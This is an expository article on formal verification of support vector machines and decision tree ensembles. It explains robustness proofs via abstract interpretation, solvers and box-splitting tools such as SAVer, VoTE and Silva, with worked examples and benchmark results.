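# Urban and Miné on verifying support vector machines, decision tree ensembles and training

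## What the review covers and the ideas it relies on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or model has a stated property on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. Computer scientists developed the first systematic proof methods for ordinary programs in the late 1960s, and chip and aircraft makers now use methods that grew out of them. Applying such methods to machine learning is much newer. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) surveys the research up to that point.

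Most of Urban and Miné's review deals with neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple connected units. The rest covers support vector machines (SVMs), tree ensembles, and formal methods for training a model and preparing its data. SVMs separate classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Tree ensembles combine the outputs of several decision trees by voting or addition.

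In *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, an overview of her research at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Urban describes her speciality as static analysis, the automatic examination of a program's code without running it. Miné, a professor at Sorbonne Université, leads a team in the same field at LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory. They posted the review as a preprint on 7 April 2021. Airbus supported it, as did the European Research Council through a grant for MOPSA, Miné's project to build program analysers. Urban also lists, in *Invited Talks*, a talk on the same subject at Airbus two months before the preprint appeared.

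### A pipeline with most of the research at one end

Urban and Miné describe machine learning as a pipeline of three stages: collecting and preparing data, training a model on it, and deploying the model to make predictions. Each stage conflicts with the practices of safety-critical engineering. Data preparation often relies on throwaway scripts that are rarely tested. Training is too random for a development process that must be predictable and traceable. A trained model has statistical assurances that depend on its training data, whereas critical software needs an acceptable failure rate under any circumstances.

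Nearly all the research Urban and Miné found deals with models that have already been trained, and most of it concerns neural networks. Neural networks take up about fifteen pages of the review, and everything else takes up about four. For support vector machines, they knew of only one verification method, the tool SAVer, which Ranzato and Zanella presented in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019). For tree ensembles, they describe seven lines of work, including the tools Silva and VoTE. The formal work on training was meant only to make models less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. For data preparation, they name one published framework, by Urban and Peter Müller, and one unpublished analysis. Their closing proposals for research accordingly cover data preparation and training as well as trained models.

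Single decision trees hardly appear in the review. Urban and Miné say this is because trees are so much easier to verify than neural networks that researchers did not find them interesting enough. Trees are easier to verify because a typical tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step, so each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space. To check how the tree behaves on a set of inputs, one finds the boxes that the set intersects and reads off their classes.

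An ensemble is harder to verify because its output depends on which leaf an input reaches in every tree. Ten trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰ combinations of leaves, more than a billion. Many of these are impossible because the boxes do not all overlap, but a verifier must still determine which ones.

### Aircraft software as the yardstick

The review uses aircraft software, where formal verification already works, as the benchmark for all these methods. Authorities certify this software under an international standard, DO-178, which prescribes how it must be verified. Manufacturers traditionally relied on huge test campaigns and human reviews, and verification came to cost more than half of the development budget. A revision in the 2010s, DO-178C, let manufacturers use formal methods for certification, with an emphasis on sound methods, which produce only correct proofs.

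Urban and Miné rely on a 2018 paper by Atki and colleagues for current practice, which describes a set of tools used in industry. One of these tools, Frama-C, checks individual functions in C programs against contracts that engineers write. Its solver completes 95% of the resulting proof tasks automatically, and the rest need human help.

Astrée, the review's main example, runs without that help. It checks complete C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses, and raises very few false alarms. AbsInt sells it, and Miné co-wrote a 2006 paper on its design.

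Urban and Miné draw two requirements, soundness and automation, from this practice. They want soundness to cover floating-point arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the program that actually runs.

This is a strict standard, and a familiar one to two specialists in the theory behind Astrée. It would be excessive for a film recommender, but it is already the rule for aircraft components, and machine learning models have begun to be used in aircraft. Urban has since worked with Airbus on a neural network that estimates braking distance. She proved, for example, that estimating the distance within the expected altitude range does not change the predicted risk of overrunning the runway. Her analysis could handle that network, but it is still limited to networks with few inputs and hundreds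 of hidden units.

The comparison with Astrée is imperfect because Astrée's users don't have to specify what they want proved. The C standard defines run-time errors for them, but no standard defines which arrangements of pixels show a seven.

### Local robustness

Researchers have mostly settled for a property that needs no such definition. Local robustness holds if a model gives one input and all its allowed perturbations the same class. Ranzato and Zanella write C for the classifier, x for the input and P(x) for the perturbation region, the set of altered inputs that an attacker may choose. Then

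Rob(C, x, P) ⇔ C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in P(x).

The usual region contains all inputs whose every feature differs from the original by at most some small number δ:

P(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every feature i }.

Mathematicians call this set an L∞ ball. With two features it is a square around x, and with three it is a cube. MNIST, a standard dataset in this literature, contains images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, and brightness scaled from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.1, the attacker can change all 784 pixels at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, so testing cannot cover them all.

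This definition of robustness compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the correct labels. A classifier that confidently mistakes a seven for a one can therefore be robust at that image, and a classifier that assigns the same class to every input is robust everywhere. The definition also applies to only one input at a time. Urban and Miné argue that global properties, which cover the whole input space, would suit safety-critical uses better.

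### Soundness and completeness

A robustness verifier is sound if Rob(C, x, P) holds whenever it outputs "robust". It is complete if it outputs "robust" whenever Rob(C, x, P) holds. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, because a verifier that never outputs "robust" is sound and one that always outputs it is complete.

A sound but incomplete verifier cannot always reach an answer, so Ranzato and Zanella add a "don't know" output, written ⊤, to the possible classes. The percentages of robust inputs reported for such verifiers are lower bounds. If a verifier of this kind proves robustness for 90 of 100 test images, the model is robust on at least 90. The other ten may be vulnerable, or the verifier may have been too coarse to prove them robust. With a complete verifier that runs to the end, the other ten are certainly vulnerable.

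Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory, shows that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Urban and Miné list three ways around this limit. A tool can rely on human help, accept only some kinds of program, or give up completeness. The trained classifiers in question are a restricted class of program, with a fixed number of steps and no open-ended loops, so a complete and automatic verifier for them is possible in principle. The obstacle is how long it takes to run.

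### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, is a theory for computing with simple descriptions of sets of values. Each description must cover every value that can occur. The kind of description used is called the abstract domain. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness to gain speed.

Urban's lecture slides, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), illustrate the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16. This method is sound because rounding up can never hide an overspend, but it gives a shopper with €15 a false alarm. Rounding each price up to the next half euro takes slightly more arithmetic but gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm.

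The simplest numerical domain is the interval. In place of a set of values for x, the analysis keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and it replaces each operation on numbers with one on bounds:

[l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂]

[l₁, u₁] − [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂]

An L∞ ball is a list of intervals, one per feature, so the analysis can represent the perturbation region exactly. It then evaluates the classifier's formula on these intervals, step by step, to get an interval for the final score. If the sign of the score determines the class, an interval wholly on one side of zero proves robustness, but the analysis is inconclusive when zero is inside the interval.

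Interval analysis can produce ranges that are too wide when a variable occurs more than once, which is called the dependency problem. Ranzato and Zanella give the example x − x, with x anywhere in [−c, c]. The answer is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [−c − c, c + c] = [−2c, 2c] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. Likewise, the multiplication rule gives [−c², c²] for x · x, although a square is never negative and the correct range is [0, c²]. Both rules are exact for unrelated variables, and the error arises only when the analysis chains operations together.

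Interval arithmetic can be too imprecise to verify a robust classifier. For example, if a classifier computes the score x − x + 1 for x in [−1, 1], the score is always 1 and the classifier is robust, but interval arithmetic yields [−1, 3], so the verifier has to output "don't know". Urban works through a less artificial example, a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two competing output scores. Interval arithmetic alone bounds the scores by [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so it can't rule out either class. When the analysis also keeps each intermediate value as a formula in the two inputs, repeated terms cancel and the bounds tighten to [2, 8] and [−1, 1]. This proves that the first score is higher for every input in the region.

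Polyhedra are a much more expressive domain than intervals. They describe a set of points by linear inequalities that may involve several variables, such as x + y ≤ 10. Suppose y always equals x and both range over [0, 1]. Intervals describe the whole unit square, but a polyhedron can describe exactly the diagonal, so the analysis can conclude that y − x = 0.

Polyhedra require a lot of computation. Intervals need two numbers per variable, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. Standard algorithms for polyhedra also keep track of corners, and even a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. Polyhedra do not remove all error, either. Urban reports a measurement on one short program with a loop, where the box around the result from polyhedra had 20% more volume than the box around the best convex description. For octagons, a domain that Miné introduced in 2001 and that takes less computation, the excess was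 60%.

Designers choose and combine domains to suit the task, and Astrée uses more than 40. An analyser for ordinary programs needs an operation called widening to reach an answer about loops that might run for a very long time. But Ranzato and Zanella point out that verifying an SVM or a neural network in this way requires no widening.

### Neural networks as the point of comparison

Methods for neural networks are also either complete or incomplete. Complete methods usually translate the network and the negation of the desired property into constraints for a general solver. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers look for solutions to logical formulas with arithmetic, while MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solvers optimise a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. If the constraints have no solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds.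 Finding this out is difficult because each unit that outputs max(0, x) may split the problem into two cases, and the general problem is NP-complete. Reluplex, an SMT-based tool from 2017, took several hours, and in one case more than two days, to verify networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Urban and Miné conclude that complete methods generally take several hours on networks with hundreds or thousands of units. Incomplete methods generally take a few minutes at most on networks with thousands of units, and one version for graphics processors handled 967,000, but they can fail to prove properties that are true. Incomplete methods often dealt better with rounding errors, since several were sound for floating-point arithmetic, whereas the guarantees of complete methods typically held only for exact real numbers and so did not meet part of the avionics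 yardstick.

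## Proving that a support vector machine is robust

A verifier can be both complete and fast for the simplest SVMs, which have two classes and a flat boundary. SAVer, the only SVM verifier that Urban and Miné knew of, decides exactly whether such a classifier is robust at an input, using little more than one multiplication per feature. It has to approximate when the boundary is curved or there are more than two classes, and much of the later work on SVMs has tried to tighten that approximation.

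### The decision function

An SVM for two classes, labelled −1 and +1, computes a score for an input x and outputs the sign of that score:

C(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − b)

The sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, the training examples that define the boundary. Each has a class yᵢ and a weight αᵢ. Training fixes the weights and the offset b, and gives every other training example a weight of zero. The function k is the kernel, which compares two inputs and determines what shapes the boundary can take. Ranzato and Zanella cover three common kernels:

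- linear: k(x, z) = x · z
- polynomial: k(x, z) = (x · z + c)ᵈ
- radial basis function (RBF): k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

The dot product x · z multiplies matching features and adds the results, and ‖x − z‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. A linear kernel gives a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features. The other two kernels allow curved boundaries. The RBF kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, so each support vector mostly affects the inputs near it.

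Each of these kernels equals a dot product in a space with more dimensions, where a flat boundary may separate classes that no flat boundary could separate in the original space. The SVM does not need to map its inputs into that space, because k gives the dot product directly.

### From a perturbation region to a verdict

SAVer starts by writing the perturbation region as a box, with one interval per feature. For pixels, it cuts the intervals off at 0 (black) and 1 (white), the limits of valid pixel values.

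For each support vector xᵢ, SAVer then computes an abstract kernel, a range that contains k(xᵢ, x′) for every x′ in the box. A polynomial kernel requires a dot product followed by repeated multiplication, and an RBF kernel requires a squared distance followed by an exponential. SAVer multiplies each range by its weight, adds the results and subtracts b to get a range for the score. It then uses the signs of the two ends to decide the verdict, as in any interval analysis.

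How often SAVer can settle the class depends on how much the range grows along the way.

### Flat boundaries

With a linear kernel, the range does not grow. In the original form of the score, each feature occurs once per support vector, so intervals would lose precision. SAVer first combines the support vectors into a single weight vector w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the score becomes w · x − b. Each feature now occurs only once, which avoids the problem that intervals have with x − x.

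If an attacker can change every feature by up to δ, feature j can move the score by up to δ|wⱼ| in either direction, and all features can push the same way at once. Ignoring limits on feature values, the score therefore covers exactly the range

w · x − b ± δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|.

The class is stable whenever |w · x − b| > δ‖w‖₁. For w = (3, −1), b = 1 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 4, so the class is stable for every δ below 0.25.

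A failed proof also shows how to attack the classifier. The attacker lowers each feature with a positive weight and raises each feature with a negative weight. At δ = 0.3 this turns (1, 1) into (0.7, 1.3), whose score is 2.1 − 1.3 − 1 = −0.2, so the class changes. One formula is enough to give a definite answer because the model is linear.

### Curved boundaries

Ranzato and Zanella show what changes with a curve in a small example, which has two features, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. With the class signs already included in the weights, the score is roughly

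0.000536(8x₁ + 7x₂)² − 0.00378(10x₁ − 4x₂)² − 0.000923(8x₁ + x₂)² + 0.00417(9x₁ − 5x₂)² + 3.33.

The input is (5, 1) and δ is 1, so x₁ lies in [4, 6] and x₂ in [0, 2]. Over this box the actual score ranges from about 0.9 to 2.3, so the classifier is robust.

Intervals cannot prove that this support vector machine is robust. They give a score range of [−9.23, 12.74], which is too wide because they treat the four squares as unrelated. The lower bound combines the largest value of the second square, which needs x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 0, with the smallest value of the fourth, which needs x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, although no input can satisfy both conditions.

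SAVer's remedy is the reduced affine form, an expression that remembers which feature each part of a value came from:

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ + aᵣεᵣ

Every ε stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Each of ε₁ to εₙ belongs to one input feature, and εᵣ collects all the approximation error. In the example x₁ becomes 5 + ε₁ and x₂ becomes 1 + ε₂, so the expression inside the first square is 47 + 8ε₁ + 7ε₂. Squaring it gives

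2209 + 752ε₁ + 658ε₂ + (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)².

The last term doesn't fit the format, so SAVer replaces it with the midpoint of its range plus a multiple of εᵣ. The rest stays exact. When SAVer adds up the four weighted squares, the ε₁ parts largely cancel, and so do the ε₂ parts. The result is

1.635 − 0.681ε₁ + 0.001ε₂ + 0.753εᵣ,

which lies between 0.20 and 3.07. The range is entirely positive, so this proves robustness.

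The printed calculation makes a small error by taking the minimum of each leftover square at a corner of the box. For example, (8ε₁ + 7ε₂)² is zero at the center. The correct minimum gives a range of about [0.13, 3.25], and the proof still holds.

Ordinary affine forms would introduce a new error symbol at every multiplication, so an SVM with thousands of support vectors would produce expressions with thousands of extra symbols, none of which helps to relate one feature to another. SAVer uses a single error symbol, which keeps the length fixed at 786 coefficients for an MNIST image. The drawback is that feature terms with opposite signs can cancel but errors can only add up, because SAVer must combine them as if they all acted in the same direction.

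Affine forms are not always more precise than intervals. Ranzato and Zanella compare the two on the polynomial (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)², with both features in [−1, 1]. Intervals give [−4, 16]. The paper prints [−6, 14] for affine forms, but this cannot be right, since the polynomial equals 15 at (1, −1). Ranzato and Zanella subtracted two error terms that they should have added, as they did in the four-vector example. The correct affine range is [−7, 15]. Their conclusion still holds, because intervals give the better lower bound and affine forms the better upper bound. SAVer therefore runs both analyses and keeps the overlap, here [−4, 15].

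### More than two classes

MNIST has ten classes, and the usual way to handle them with SVMs is to train one two-class SVM for each pair of classes, 45 in all. Each SVM's output counts as a vote for one of its two classes, and the prediction is the class with the most votes.

SAVer keeps a minimum and a maximum number of votes for each class. When one of the 45 pairwise classifiers gives a definite result, SAVer adds a vote to both numbers for the winning class. When the result is inconclusive, it adds a vote only to the maximum for each of the two classes. SAVer can rule out a class when its maximum is lower than another class's minimum.

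This procedure is incomplete even if all the two-class verdicts are exact. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and a region of just two inputs. Class 1 wins three of its four comparisons at each input, and no other class wins more than two, so the classifier is robust. But class 1 loses to class 5 at one input and to class 4 at the other, so it is guaranteed only two votes over the region. Class 5 beats classes 1 and 2 at the first input and classes 3 and 4 at the second, so its maximum is four. SAVer can't rule out class 5 as the winner, because it doesn't track which wins happen at the same input. The linear case is therefore exact for two classes but not for ten.

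### Rounding

SAVer also accounts for the limited precision of computer arithmetic, as verification for avionics must. Following a method that Miné had published for program analysis, it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For intervals, the guarantee then also covers a deployed classifier that performs the same operations in the same order. The wider bounds can't produce a false proof, but they can make SAVer answer "don't know" in a borderline case, even for a linear SVM.

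### Results on images

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format. They left out the test images that the SVMs misclassified. The RBF classifier had the highest share of provably robust images. Interval analysis took a few milliseconds per image. Affine forms were much more precise and took at most half a second per image.

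SVMs trained on more examples were less provably robust, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. A less precise analysis could also explain this, since larger training sets usually produce more support vectors and each one adds to the error term.

They also compared SAVer's results with published ones for DeepPoly, a neural network verifier based on abstract interpretation. Both sets of results used the first 100 MNIST test images. The DeepPoly results covered two networks. One, with sigmoid units, had adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it so that it becomes more robust. The other had ordinary training.

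| δ | RBF SVM (SAVer) | Degree-9 polynomial SVM (SAVer) | Sigmoid network (DeepPoly) | Small network (DeepPoly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The gap at δ = 0.03 is large, though the DeepPoly figures are approximate because Ranzato and Zanella read them off charts. The two verifiers were run on different models, so the gap doesn't show which verifier is better. The small network's 10% is also only a lower bound on its robustness. Still, the figures show that an SVM with no special training can have more proven robustness on MNIST than a network trained to resist attacks. The test is mild, since a δ of 0.03 is about eight of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

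### A tighter bound from optimisation

SAVer's main weakness on curved boundaries is the error that accumulates in εᵣ. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, avoid affine forms and treat verification as an optimisation problem. They look for the lowest value of ŷ · f(x′) in the perturbation region, where f is the score and ŷ is the predicted class, −1 or +1. If the minimum is above zero, the SVM is robust.

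Finding that minimum exactly can be very hard, so they borrow a method designed for neural networks. They first rewrite the SVM as a network. A polynomial SVM becomes a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit takes the dot product of the input with one support vector, adds c and raises the result to the power d. An RBF SVM needs two hidden layers, one to square the differences between features and one to compute the exponentials.

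The equations that link one layer to the next make the problem hard. The Lagrangian dual method removes them and adds a penalty to the objective for each one, equal to a multiplier times the amount by which the equation fails. An actual input satisfies all the equations, so its penalty is zero and its score is unchanged. But the search now also includes combinations of values that no input could produce, so the new minimum may be lower than the true one. It can't be higher, so if the new minimum is above zero, the true minimum is too.

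Without the linking equations, the problem splits into many small problems with one variable each, which are easy to solve. The program adjusts the multipliers on those equations to raise the bound and stops as soon as the bound becomes positive. Since any set of multipliers gives a valid bound, stopping early can miss a proof but can't produce a false one, at least in exact arithmetic. Liu and colleagues ran the method in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and don't describe any outward rounding like SAVer's.

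Liu and colleagues compared the dual method with SAVer on SVMs for easy pairs of classes, such as the digits 0 and 1, and for hard ones, such as 4 and 9 or shirts and coats. On linear kernels, both methods proved the same share of images robust, as they should if SAVer is exact for those kernels. The dual method did as well or slightly better on polynomial kernels and clearly better on RBF kernels. They tested only 100 images per dataset, and the dual method handles only two classes. They concede that it is no faster than SAVer.

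### Feature importance and fairness

Urban later worked on SAVer with the Padua group. The resulting paper, *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*, puts the affine forms to a second use. Pal, Ranzato and colleagues presented it in January 2024 at VMCAI, a conference on verification and abstract interpretation.

They measure the importance of feature i by |aᵢ|, the size of its coefficient in the final affine form. In the four-vector example above, x₁ would get 0.681 and x₂ only 0.001. For a linear SVM, the coefficients are proportional to the weights in w, so the measure is exact. It is less reliable for curved boundaries because it leaves out the error term, which in the four-vector example is 0.753, larger than either coefficient.

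The usual alternative, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one feature across a dataset and measures how much accuracy drops. Pal and colleagues compared both measures with a baseline that counted how often changing a single feature altered the class at thousands of random points. Their measure was closer to the baseline in most cases. It was further away for a polynomial SVM trained on Compas, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and they suspect that the affine forms were too imprecise there. Their measure was also much faster, taking half a second for one RBF classifier where permutation importance took about seven hours.

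The same paper uses SAVer to verify individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. Formally, this is local robustness with a different perturbation region, which might contain everyone who differs from a given person only in gender or race, or only by up to 5% in certain numerical features.

Both of SAVer's domains handle categorical features such as race poorly. Programmers usually encode such a feature as a group of indicators, one per category, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. If a colour can be red or green but not blue, intervals allow each of the first two indicators to be anything from 0 to 1, so the analysis also covers impossible cases such as (1, 1, 0) and (0.4, 0.8, 0). Pal and colleagues added a domain that stores two values for each indicator, one for when its category applies and one for when it doesn't.

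On the RBF classifier for Compas, this raised the share of people with a fairness proof from 66.9% to 89.3%. A search for counterexamples showed that the true figure is at most 93.0%, which leaves 3.7% of people undecided. The search uses the signs of the coefficients to choose the most promising corner of the region, much like the attack on a linear SVM. For linear classifiers, the proofs and counterexamples together decided every case on all three datasets.

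Polynomial kernels remained a problem. On Compas, Pal and colleagues could prove fairness for only 0.1% of people, and their counterexamples showed only that the true figure was at most 71.4%.

### SVMs on a general platform

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general approach. CAISAR is an open-source platform from CEA List, a French public research institute. Users write a property in one language, and CAISAR translates it for nine existing verifiers. It also turns an SVM into the kind of graph that neural network verifiers accept, with one stage for the kernel, one for the pairwise comparisons and one for counting votes.

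To check this translation, they used the neural network verifier PyRAT to run ten robustness queries on a linear MNIST classifier from SAVer's collection. PyRAT and SAVer agreed on all ten, finding eight images robust and two not. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per image. SAVer, the specialised tool, took about 45 milliseconds, so it was about 450 times faster. The agreement is reassuring for linear SVMs, but ten queries on the easiest kernel are little evidence that the translation works for nonlinear ones.

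In return, CAISAR offers a wider choice of properties. SAVer can only check that a class stays the same throughout a region. CAISAR's language can also express, for example, that two models give nearly the same output on every valid input, or that a property holds when one model feeds its output into another. But such properties can be hard to prove. When Alberti and colleagues tried to prove that two neural networks give nearly the same output, every verifier ran out of time.

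Maintenance may matter more than speed to a prospective user. Alberti and colleagues report that SAVer no longer seems to be under active development, whereas CAISAR has a dedicated team and long-term support from CEA List. SAVer is still one of the nine verifiers that CAISAR can call.

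## Proving that a decision tree ensemble is robust

SVMs with nonlinear kernels are hard to verify exactly because their arithmetic widens the intervals. A single decision tree does no arithmetic, so interval analysis loses no precision. Exact verification becomes difficult when several trees contribute to one answer.

### From one tree to many

Most tree libraries use univariate splits, which test one feature at a time. For example, if the path to a leaf requires x₁ ≤ 0.6, x₂ > 0.3 and x₁ > 0.2, the leaf's box has x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ above 0.3.

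In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use these boxes to find the smallest change to an input that alters the class a tree predicts. For each feature, they measure the gap between the input's value and the box, which is zero if the value is inside. The largest gap is the L∞ distance to the leaf. For instance, the input (0.7, 0.5) is 0.1 away from the box above. The tree is robust up to the distance of the nearest leaf with a different class. One pass through the tree finds that leaf, so the time grows linearly with the number of nodes.

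Random forests and gradient boosting are the two common kinds of ensemble. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random part of the data and features, then averages the outputs or takes a vote. Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the remaining error. If the right answer is 10 and the trees so far add up to 7, the next tree learns to output 3. Urban and Miné write that each new tree in gradient boosting learns from the examples that earlier trees misclassified, which better describes AdaBoost, an older kind of boosting. These differences in training hardly matter for verification, since all these models add up values from the leaves.

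A small ensemble with one feature shows why adding the trees' outputs makes robustness harder to prove. Tree 1 outputs +2 if x ≤ 0.6 and −0.5 otherwise. Tree 2 outputs −1.5 if x ≤ 0.4 and +1 otherwise. The sign of the sum gives the class, and the attacker can choose any x from 0.3 to 0.7.

The quickest check adds each tree's lowest output, −0.5 and −1.5, to get −2. This is a sound lower bound, but it proves nothing because it is negative. No input actually gives −2, since x would have to be above 0.6 and at most 0.4. Only three combinations of leaves are possible:

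| x | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | +2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | −0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |

The sum is always positive, so the ensemble is robust. The quick check fails because it treats two uses of one feature as unrelated, as interval arithmetic does with the two occurrences of x in x − x.

With many trees and features, it can take a very long time to find out which combinations are possible. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general. A proposed attack is easy to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Chen and colleagues showed that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time is at most proportional to the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. That is manageable for a few trees or features, but not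 for hundreds of trees that classify images with 784 pixels.

### Handing the problem to a solver

Kantchelian and colleagues expressed the search for the nearest attack as a MILP. The two-tree example shows how such an encoding can work. Let p be 1 if x ≤ 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if x ≤ 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The sum of the trees is then

2p − 0.5(1 − p) − 1.5q + (1 − q) = 0.5 + 2.5(p − q).

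Any x that is at most 0.4 is also at most 0.6, so the encoding includes the constraint q ≤ p. The sum therefore can't fall below 0.5.

The encoding grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster. When Chen and colleagues ran the MILP method, it took about a hundredth of a second per input on an ensemble of four trees and 68 minutes on 300 trees of depth 8, trained on the particle physics dataset HIGGS. They also tried letting variables such as p and q take fractional values, which usually makes such problems much easier. On HIGGS this still took 50 minutes, and the distance it proved safe was only an eighth of the distance to the nearest attack.

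SMT solvers can use the same tests. Sato and colleagues used such a solver to check general requirements on an ensemble's output, and extended each counterexample to a range of violating inputs. Urban and Miné report that the method was practical for fewer than 200 trees with a depth below 5, and that each extra level of depth multiplied the time by 10 to 100. VeriGB, a tool by Einziger and colleagues, checks the local robustness of boosted trees. It discards paths that are too far from the input and checks the classes in parallel. According to the review, it still often needed more than ten minutes for ensembles of 100 trees with depths up to 10.

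### Looking for boxes that overlap

Chen and colleagues replace the general solver with a search that uses the geometry of boxes. They discard every leaf whose box lies outside the perturbation region, then link any two remaining leaves from different trees whose boxes overlap. In the two-tree example, this links every such pair except the −0.5 leaf and the −1.5 leaf.

A combination of leaves is possible if every pair in it has a link, because the inputs that reach each leaf form a box. If several intervals overlap in pairs, the highest lower end is below the lowest upper end, so they all share some values. The same holds for boxes, since the argument applies to each feature separately. It does not hold for all shapes. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without having a point in common.

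Listing every linked combination still takes too long for a large ensemble. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the trees into small groups, usually of two to four, and find the possible combinations within each group exactly. They then add up each group's worst value as if the groups were unrelated. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to the nearest attack. Merging groups tightens the bound, and the user can stop merging at any time.

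The review reports that this method was more than 3,000 times faster on HIGGS, which matches the original paper's timings of 1.29 seconds for the method and 68 minutes for the MILP, a factor of 3,163. But the MILP found the exact distance, 0.0028 on average, while the faster method found only a lower bound of 0.0022. A more careful way of combining the groups raised this bound to 0.0023 but reduced the speed-up to a factor of 185. The speed-up was also unusually large on HIGGS. For ordinary boosted trees on the other eight datasets, it ranged from 3.4 to 117.

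### Splitting boxes until the answer is certain

VoTE and Silva begin with the quick check and do more work only where it fails. John Törnblom of the aircraft manufacturer Saab developed VoTE with Simin Nadjm-Tehrani. The version described in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) went through every possible combination of leaves. It could handle 25 trees of depth 20 with six features, but struggled with images.

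Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's follow-up, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, added a loop with three verdicts: pass, fail and unsure. In the two-tree example, the first bounds on the sum are −2 and 3, so the verdict is unsure. VoTE then splits the region at Tree 1's threshold, 0.6. When x is at most 0.6, Tree 1 outputs 2 and the sum is at least 0.5. When x is above 0.6, Tree 1 outputs −0.5 and Tree 2 can only output +1, so the sum is 0.5. Both pieces pass, so VoTE doesn't need to split at Tree 2's threshold.

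On a vehicle collision dataset, the loop cut the verification time for a forest of 25 trees with depth 15 from 1,637 seconds to 2 seconds. It also made it feasible to verify forests that classify whole MNIST images. With changes of at most one grey level per pixel, VoTE checked the test set on a forest of 50 trees with depth 10 in about two hours, but it timed out after seven hours with 75 trees. In one of the slower runs, a single image took up 34% of the time.

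Ranzato and Zanella (2020) presented Silva in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. It uses a similar procedure but puts it in the framework of abstract interpretation. Silva treats the forest as one huge tree. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains that each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next. Silva explores this combined tree only as far as necessary, starting with the boxes most likely to contain an attack. If it finds an attack, it returns a whole box of altered inputs that change the class.

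Ranzato and Zanella proved that Silva is complete if its abstract domain can represent the trees' tests exactly. Boxes, which bound each feature by an interval, can do this when each test uses a single feature. For a test on two features, such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3, the method would need octagons. Splitting the input region eventually leaves boxes that each reach a single leaf in every tree, so boxes give a complete verifier here, although they gave an incomplete one for SVMs with curved decision boundaries.

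The review says that Silva was generally faster than VoTE and handled up to 150 trees of depth 10. On 100 boosted trees of depth 10, Silva took 147 seconds for the MNIST test set and VoTE took 974. VoTE was faster on one small forest, taking 11 seconds to Silva's 20. Silva processed the 150-tree ensemble in about 2.6 hours, but with a limit of 60 seconds per image. It found that the model classified 92.2% (±0.4 percentage points) of the images correctly and robustly, which means that about 80 of the 10,000 images remained undecided.

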